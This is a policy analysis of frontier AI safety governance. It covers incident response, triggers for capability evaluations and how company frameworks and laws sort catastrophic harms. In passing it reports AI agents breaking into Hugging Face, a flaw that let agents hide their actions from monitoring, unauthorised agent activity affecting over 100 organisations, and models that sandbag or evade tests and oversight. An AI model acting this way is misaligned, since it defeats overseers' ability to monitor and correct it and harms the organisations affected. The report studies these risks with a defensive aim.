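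In a pilot review earlier in 2026, independent reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

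Since July, OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, and one incident may have affected several organisations. But the number suggests that small failures were much more common than the public list implied, and that many victims didn't know about them, which matters because the model above counts only warnings that someone notices.

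Two other steps went beyond repairs. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could check repairs themselves instead of relying on the developer's account, provided the companies let them report what they find.

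### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems
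- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- outside auditors who assess the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them

The accord addresses the summer's failures fairly directly. But it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

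There is some reason to doubt voluntary promises of this kind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that eight had not done so. It also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, companies might accept a little more risk each time and never reach a point where they had to stop.

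The accord's supporters can reply that it came faster than a law would have. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it.

The companies have since promised to set up the accord's internal teams and hire its auditors by the end of 2026, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). They want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the Hugging Face attack. If T is half a year in the original example, the chance of acting in time is about 86%, but only if a committee meeting is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

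iDNES.cz reports that Trump doesn't share the fear that people could lose control of AI, and that he says nobody can hold back its development. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes studying whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement could let others use warnings that would otherwise stay private. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

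The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, which may have to hand over documents and send executives to testify. According to Baker Botts, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors, but promised to enforce existing laws strictly. Strict enforcement could punish careless companies without a new licensing system, though it would usually begin after the misconduct.

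State laws already create firmer duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. But both states passed their laws in 2025, so these laws are not responses to the 2026 incidents.

The steps differ a good deal in how long they are likely to last.

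| Step | Status | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause after the September incident | Ended on 1 October | Already over |
| Block on internet access during training | In place when training resumed | A decision by OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported in September | A decision by OpenAI to release it |
| Repairs to known flaws | Reported by OpenAI, some without outside checks | New software that reintroduces them |
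| White House accord | Companies are setting up teams and audits | A company's decision to ignore it |
| FTC investigation | Open | The agency's decision to close it |
| State reporting laws | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York | New legislation or a court ruling |

Even a temporary measure can do lasting good, since the 11 days before training resumed gave OpenAI time to find and fix flaws. But most of the new restraints depend on the companies' own decisions, and a company under pressure from competitors could abandon them once public attention moves on.

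China's government acted faster on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that many Chinese companies and local governments adopted in early 2026. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, according to Zhang and colleagues. This was manageable because the government could give orders to these organisations, and they could go back to working without the agent. A government is much less certain to act as quickly against a system that its hospitals or armed forces rely on.

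### What a response system would contain

In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and official guidance applies the same four phases to AI. Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each phase but focus mainly on prevention. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes.

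Early warning depends on which events people have to report. Under SB 53, theft of a model's trained parameters counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. By then, the thieves may have made copies that nobody can recover. For the most dangerous diseases, such as smallpox, international health rules require a country to report even a single case without waiting to see whether it spreads.

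Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within the scope of the rules. Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model parameters and a developer's loss of control lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. For other incidents, the assessor considers whether several have the same root cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

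They tried these criteria on ten incidents in a paper exercise. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The criteria worked well for a sudden, serious event with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude. The criteria also produced an alert for the exposed Moltbook database, where the damage was small but criminals could have done much more.

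Harms made up of many small events were harder to assess. Each sexualised image that users made with Grok rated 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to matter internationally. The assessors could escalate the case only by treating the images as one incident, which rated 4 or 5. Even then, the scale fitted badly, because it had no good measure of distress or lost dignity, and no single category of harm reached 4.

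Continuous harms fit even less well. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An emergency declared whenever such cases occur would never end, but nobody would respond if they never counted as one. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set level. Regulators would look for an abnormal change in the number or severity of cases, but companies would first have to agree on definitions and collect comparable figures.

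In one of the cases without an international response, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because AI did not cause the shooting. That may be right for an international body, but local police would have wanted the warning. Ten incidents are also too few to show how often the criteria would miss a serious one, and other assessors might have judged the same cases differently.

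Once a developer knows about a problem, it needs ways to limit the harm without cutting off everyone. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. The change makes AI agents much more useful, and attackers use them to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit but exempts emergency services and other essential customers it has approved in advance. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards.

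The exemption protects customers who already depend on the model. Few customers depended on the chatbot Tay when Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours, or on the science model Galactica when Meta withdrew it after three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that completely shutting down a widely used model could cause deaths in some industries and drive customers to less careful competitors. They recommended arranging substitutes beforehand and including the right to impose restrictions in contracts. For failures too fast for people to handle, they suggested restrictions that start automatically.

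If the developer has lost control of the model, others have to act. Companies that rent out computing power could watch for an AI system copying itself and cut off its access. Developers could also arrange in advance for outside experts to help. Zhang and colleagues recommend blame-free investigations after an incident, so that staff are more willing to report mistakes, and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

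Governments don't yet know which of these abilities they most need. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should stop preparing mainly for the disasters they consider most likely. Flu was the top pandemic risk on Britain's national register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not allow for a disease that spread before people had symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The paper instead proposes imagining a wide range of crises and finding out which abilities would help in many of them.

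The scenarios cover loss of control, biological threats, cyberattacks and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each one, raters judged whether a measure would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how well the measure would work and how much harm it would do.

In a pilot, loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 rated measures at once, and none of those measures had a substitute. If each of 12 measures had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work would be only about 28%. These scenarios also had the largest gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise, at 62%. The gap was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where health agencies and security teams already do some of the work.

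Measures for coordinating institutions and countries helped in the most scenarios, but they rarely changed the outcome by themselves. The ability to cut off a deployed model helped in fewer scenarios but was more likely to decide the outcome. A government that chose only the most widely useful measures could therefore coordinate well and still be unable to cut off a deployed model.

Mengesha and colleagues say they do not hold these findings strongly. They rated only 13 of the 65 measures on their list, each at most twice. In a full assessment, several experts would rate each of 1,820 combinations (65 measures in 28 scenarios).

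Two of the recommendations are cheap enough for a government to adopt now. It can decide which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and check whether it has working contacts with AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators. Chatham House, a British policy institute, found that officials had to build such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

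## Where is a test that fires at first appearance early enough?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model still needs time to act, so a test fires early enough if people can put safeguards in place before the first harm could occur. Suppose safeguards take six months to build. A test that fires today is early enough if nobody could do harm with the model for another year, but too late if somebody could do harm next month, however accurate the test is.

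Some of that time passes before the developer knows about the ability. If it tests every three months, a model could cross the threshold the day after one test, and nobody would find out until the next test.

Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Suppose users with better instructions or tools can get about 1.4 times the ability that testers measure, and that ability doubles every four months. The model's real ability is then two months of progress ahead of its test results. If the developer needs another six months to build safeguards, the trigger needs a lead of:

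3 + 2 + 6 = 11 months

An ability that doubles every four months would double 2.75 times in 11 months, so the trigger has to be set at 2^(−2.75), or about 15%, of the dangerous level. For example, if the dangerous task would take a skilled person 100 hours, the developer should start building safeguards once its model can complete 15-hour tasks.

The developer can set the trigger higher if it can withhold the model until the safeguards exist. The six months of building then delay the release without exposing anyone to harm, so the trigger only has to allow for the first five months. It can be set at 2^(−5/4), or about 42%, of the dangerous level, which is 42 hours in the example.

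These numbers are illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Trigger if the developer cannot withhold the model | Trigger if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 42% |
| The developer tests every month | 21% | 59% |
| Safeguards take a year to build | 5% | 42% |
| Users get four times the ability that testers measure | 5% | 15% |
| Ability doubles every two months | 3% | 25% |

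The calculation needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete. Biology tests usually consist of separate questions and procedures, so nobody can use them to say that a model has reached 15% of the ability to make a weapon.

It also assumes smooth progress, but capability jumps from one model to the next. A model five times as capable as the last one could pass both a 42% trigger and the dangerous level at once. A test before release would still catch it, but only after the developer had trained the model and perhaps used it internally.

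### Where the trigger has to sit

A trigger set at the dangerous capability itself is enough if the developer can withhold or recall the model and the model cannot do the harm inside the laboratory. For example, a chatbot that could help a beginner make a known poison hurts nobody until someone outside the company follows its advice. If the developer tests every version just before release, it can also leave the interval between tests out of the calculation. Only the two-month gap remains, so the developer can set the trigger at about 71% of the dangerous level.

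Recalling a model is a weaker protection than withholding it because it can't help people already harmed, but it can interrupt a project that is still under way. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons indicated that AI would contribute mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated conversations. A developer that notices a user seeking this kind of help after a few weeks may be able to close the account before the weapon is finished.

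Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, so the trigger for an open-weight model must fire before release. People who hold copies can remove the safeguards, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges, and they can go on improving the model for years. If better tools and extra training raised its ability by half each year, it would be more than three times as able after three years, so even a perfect test on the day of release would need a threshold at about 30% of the dangerous level. OpenAI's testing rules partly allow for this by stating that testers should give a model extra training, as an outsider might, before the company publishes the model's parameters.

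Google DeepMind may still publish a model that has reached one of its thresholds if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. That could be right for a model that helps defenders more than attackers. But the company could not correct a mistake, so it would need stronger evidence than for a model it could withdraw.

Stealing a model's parameters has much the same effect as publishing them, so a developer has to protect a dangerous model's parameters as soon as they exist, which may be months before release. OpenAI, for example, requires security controls while it is still developing a High model.

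For a harm that could arise during training or internal use, only early-warning indicators come early enough. A test of the full capability requires a model that already has it, and running that model may be enough to cause the harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. The developer has to isolate and monitor the model before the capability appears, so the developer must act on a component skill, an earlier version of the model or a forecast.

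Company rules cover this period unevenly. If forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, OpenAI can assess a version of the model from partway through training. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A model that reaches it needs deployment safeguards before release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

Stopping work can make up for a trigger that fires too late. OpenAI's April 2025 rules require it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the time, the company expected to update those rules before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only once Astra might already have reached it. A halt gains time only at the company that stops, and it cannot reverse harm the model has already done.

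Early-warning indicators are also necessary when the developer doesn't control the defence. Withholding one model won't protect a hospital with vulnerable computers for long if another developer releases a similar model. If hospitals need two years to replace those computers and testing takes five months, the lead is 29 months. The trigger would then have to be set at about 0.7% of the dangerous level, which on the scale used above is a 40-minute task instead of a 100-hour one.

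Success on a 40-minute task is weak evidence that a later model will complete a 100-hour task. Governments and hospitals therefore have to start building defences that take a long time based on a forecast, or because the defences are worth having anyway.

### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

One way developers can act earlier is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out, even if nobody has shown that the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a safety margin.

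The "cannot rule out" rule makes sense because many tests are more informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. A model that answers them all might help, or might fail at practical problems the questions leave out. Under the rule, a developer adds safeguards to the second model before releasing it, rather than releasing it and studying it until there is proof of danger.

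Anthropic used the rule in May 2025. The rule's threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next frontier model whether or not that model turned out to need them.

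That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, before it had determined whether they were necessary. The two launches were about three months apart. If the protections had taken six months to build, as in the example, a company that waited for the new model's results would have had to delay the release or launch without them.

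Anthropic also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. If the final assessment takes two months, a developer needs a lead of 13 months instead of 11, unless it builds safeguards during the assessment.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can do tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company treated the model as High for biology and chemistry although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. The company took the same precaution with the reasoning model in its *GPT-5* system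 card, and NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the approach to other developers.

A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had. The protections are the same on the day of release, but Anthropic can remove the provisional ones if it later finds them unnecessary. This makes it easier for the company to be cautious, but outsiders may need to check whether the protections are still in place months later, when fewer people are paying attention.

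### Alert thresholds and leading indicators

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could enable severe harm. Under its February 2025 rules, each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company also tries to test models with the tools and extra computing power that others may add, to narrow the gap between tested and real ability.

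The 2026 version lets Google DeepMind test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the safety buffer. When a model triggers an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level, the response may be to change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same discretion to dismiss an inconvenient warning.

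Google's models have triggered the cyber alert more than once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a model that crossed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports the same for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. The early warning gave Google time to prepare, as a buffer should. But if every new model triggers the alert, Google can no longer use it to tell how much time is left and needs another marker closer to the critical level.

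OpenAI uses a pair of indicators for AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A **leading indicator** should appear before the change that people are worried about, while a **lagging indicator** appears once the change is under way. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if either of these is true:

- It is an AI agent that does scientific research better than people can.
- It produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

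For the second indicator, OpenAI gives the example of progressing from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If "several months" means three, about three generations of models would appear before the indicator fired. That is too late to prevent the acceleration, but it is a check on the leading indicator. A model might do badly on a research test and still speed up research in practice, and the company could see that in its own rate of progress.

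Even the leading indicator describes a model that may already be able to transform research. OpenAI's High level gives more warning. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI says that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level.

Google DeepMind also plans to use its own rate of progress as evidence. It reasons that an attacker might work harder than its testers to get weapons advice from a model, but that no outside group is likely to work much harder than Google at using AI for AI research. The gap between a model's tested and real ability should therefore be smaller for AI research than for weapons advice.

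Signs of faster research matter for every other threshold too. Suppose a developer has set its cyber threshold at 15%, and cyber ability starts to double every two months instead of four. The threshold would then leave four and a half months for testing and building safeguards, which takes nine. The developer would have to lower the threshold to 3% or have safeguards ready before any test required them.

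### What early triggers cost

The earlier a trigger fires, the more false alarms it will cause. How much they matter depends on what the developer has to do in response.

The measures Anthropic took for Claude Opus 4 were a fairly small burden. The filters initially covered only biological weapons, and approved organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and add moderately to computing costs. Halting a large training run for months would be a far greater burden. A weak early sign can therefore justify more frequent tests and work on safeguards, while a halt needs stronger evidence or a harm that could begin inside the laboratory.

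A developer can compare the cost of adding unnecessary safeguards with the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and, if the model is dangerous, would prevent $10 billion of harm on average. They are then worth adding once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2%. Because nobody can rule out a danger completely, "cannot rule out" is a much clearer rule with a probability threshold like this.

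Developers have published few such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity.

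Several of the criteria correspond to parts of the lead-time calculation.

| Needed for the calculation | What the study looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trigger sits | Capability thresholds with numbers | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| Interval between tests | A stated testing frequency | 7 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Gap between tested and real ability | An account of how later improvements could raise a model's ability | 7 of 12 scored 10% or less |
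| Time to build safeguards | A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |

Many thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much uplift is meaningful, so outsiders cannot tell whether a trigger is set at 15% of the dangerous level or at 90%. A developer without a measurable standard for its safeguards will also struggle to estimate how long those safeguards will take to build.

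Some companies are much more specific about how often they test. Anthropic received full marks for stating its testing intervals in both time and growth in computing power. The Korean company Naver tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold, and Microsoft re-evaluates its models at least every six months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the same 12 companies address testing frequency. Only five scored above 10% on it, so at least four seem to mention the subject without committing to much, unless the two reviews used different versions of the rules.

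Thresholds can also become vaguer over time. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly by example, as progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. A later version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the April 2026 version keeps that wording. Outsiders with the right data could check whether the rate of progress had doubled, but they would have to guess how much acceleration the company considers substantial.

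Companies may have scored low for reasons other than carelessness. Stelling and colleagues graded published documents, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. They also compared a new field with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Some critics of rigid commitments argue that a precise threshold can distort a company's judgement if it is wrong. But a company can publish a provisional number and explain any later change. Others could then see whether it moved the threshold because of new evidence or because a model was about to cross it.

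Even a precise threshold fails if a model recognises a test and hides its ability. This is one form of **sandbagging**, OpenAI's term for performance in a test that differs significantly from performance in real conditions. At the rate of progress in the example, a model that showed only a quarter of its ability would appear eight months behind its real level. Developers could correct for this if they knew the fraction, but they can't measure it if the model hides its ability well. OpenAI plans to find test methods that overcome the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. If that limit is high enough, the company would have to treat every advanced model as potentially dangerous.

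Developers can also test whether a model is able to evade tests and oversight. At the first level in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model can recognise a test if prompted and may underperform when told to. At the second, it can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. Google DeepMind added a similar threshold in April 2026, for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use.

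A developer that discovers a model can hide its abilities knows to stop relying on low scores in other tests. The developer has to discover this while models are still bad at hiding abilities, because a model that could reliably hide its other abilities could hide this one too.

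## How do company frameworks and laws sort harms today?

A developer sets capability thresholds only for dangers it has decided to test for, so someone has to sort harms before any evaluation trigger can take effect. Companies and lawmakers already do this. They all consider how severe a harm would be, and some also consider how suddenly it would happen and whether anyone could repair it.

### The five tests in OpenAI's framework

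The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes this division most explicitly. A risk must pass all five tests in the table for OpenAI to measure the related ability at each major release and prepare safeguards in advance. The examples of failure are illustrations and do not come from OpenAI.

| Test | What must be true | A risk that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the AI ability to severe harm | A general fear of AI with no account of what would go wrong |
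| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | A gradual loss of public trust |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Wrong medical advice kills one patient |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI | A trained chemist makes a poison from a textbook |
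| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or cannot avoid it because no feasible remedy exists | Job losses over ten years that retraining could repair |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes it a priority to prepare in advance for abilities that pass these tests. In a footnote in the framework, OpenAI acknowledges that experience is not enough for new dangers, which may need significant safeguards "to reduce the risk of harms that have never been realized."

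A harm can pass the fifth test by being either sudden or impossible to repair later, so a slow harm can pass too. Asbestos might have passed because doctors could not prevent the cancers once workers had breathed in the fibres. Slow harms from AI are more likely to fail because nobody can measure them well before release or because a remedy exists.

The fixed date in the "net new" test keeps a gradual increase in danger from going unnoticed. Suppose each of five successive models makes an attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. A company that compared each model only with the one before it would see a modest increase each time, but by the fifth model the attack would be more than five times as likely to succeed as it was at the start.

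The framework also says that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The rule is partly justified, since withholding help does little good when criminals can get it elsewhere, but it means that the least careful developer can influence how much protection others provide.

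Three areas passed the tests in 2025:

- **Biological and chemical abilities.** OpenAI thinks a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions, with few defences available to society.
- **Cybersecurity.** Attackers could disable military or industrial systems, and a model that escaped OpenAI's own controls could undermine its protection against every other risk.
- **AI self-improvement.** Research could speed up until the company's oversight no longer caught new dangers. OpenAI calls this risk only "potentially irremediable", so it evidently does not demand certainty on the fifth test.

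OpenAI's framework requires different protections for the categories that pass its tests. At the High level, biological and chemical abilities require security controls and safeguards against misuse before outside release. Cyber abilities also require safeguards against the model acting on its own during large-scale internal use, while self-improvement requires only security controls. AI Lab Watch objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

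OpenAI's Research Categories, which have no High or Critical levels, cover five other abilities a model might have: working alone for long periods, underperforming in tests, surviving and copying itself without help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. Some of these abilities need better tests, while others matter mainly because they could weaken protection against the tracked risks. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, and that anyone trying to build a weapon also faces physical barriers, such as obtaining the nuclear material.

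### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework, published in December 2023, did track persuasion. Its Critical level, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its safety framework in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, now covers part of the risk, and the company's usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Staff also investigate misuse, including influence operations, in which a government or group secretly tries to sway public opinion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) describes this as a move to terms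 of service and monitoring after release.

The framework does not identify which test persuasion failed, but it refers to the definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main reason. An influence campaign rarely kills thousands of people directly. The developer may be able to spot the campaign in its records and close the accounts, and journalists can expose it. Detecting and responding is reasonable for known kinds of campaigns.

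Leaving persuasion out of the framework is less reasonable for a model anywhere near the old Critical level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that society could not cope with such a model even if it had warning and tried to prepare, and that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". People who have been persuaded may not realise it, and they may include the officials who would have to respond. Mowshowitz also relays a suggestion to make persuasion at least a Research Category. OpenAI says it still studies the persuasive abilities of its models, so this would have added little work, and it would have committed the company to reviewing the evidence periodically.

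European rules have since brought the subject back. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says shows how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it.

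OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three and has set three levels of risk for each. It has set no levels for manipulation and is still working out how to assess it. It maintains that many manipulation risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". A law can therefore make a company add a harm to its list without changing how the company handles that harm.

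The Model Spec cannot yet fully replace a threshold either. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the 29 October 2026 version tells models to help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

### Has OpenAI published its rewritten framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by 1 December 2026. In its 18 August announcement, it promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to better reflect the abilities of future models, but it set no date and did not mention the five tests. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building and mostly dates to December 2023, although the five tests are newer.

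In the meantime, OpenAI has kept using the old levels. It applied the existing cyber criteria to Astra in September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access.

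The internet rule applies to every frontier model, so it protects against abilities that nobody has measured yet or that a developer has underestimated. In July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

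### How other developers choose

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is the closest to OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges borrowing from it. Meta requires a harm to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It has no separate test of measurability, but it counts a harm as plausible only if Meta can simulate a scenario leading to that harm. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI self-improvement.

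Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, so a model doesn't cross them by providing help that is already widely available. But when several companies' models reach the same ability at about the same time, each company could argue that its own model adds nothing unique.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on severity. In 2023, the policy described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. These criteria resemble OpenAI's severity and "net new" tests, but Anthropic did not add a formal test of speed or reversibility. The versions in force in 2025 had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but not for cyberattacks,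 which Anthropic was still studying. Version 3, from February 2026, keeps chemical and biological weapons and automated research among its main concerns. Anthropic handles many everyday harms, such as fraud and election misinformation, through its usage policy.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind added a critical level for manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The framework also covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and models that might evade human control. Both companies have the same difficulty measuring persuasion, so their different choices suggest that neither evidence nor technical necessity forced OpenAI's decision.

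### What the laws count as catastrophic

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. When they look for other systemic risks, they consider whether a risk has "high velocity", meaning that it can occur faster than people can mitigate it, and whether it is "difficult or impossible to reverse", though a risk can be systemic without either characteristic.

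Reversibility also affects how quickly the Code requires developers to report an incident. They have two days after learning that a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days for a death. Death is also irreversible, so the shorter deadline makes sense only because damage to a power grid or water supply can harm many other people while officials wait.

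California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk by its scale and has no test of reversibility. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The law excludes information that people could readily find elsewhere, a narrower version of the "net new" test.

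SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risks. It does not set capability thresholds or forbid the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement. The framework describes the law's severity bar as more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries, but it gives these figures only as an example of the risks it covers.

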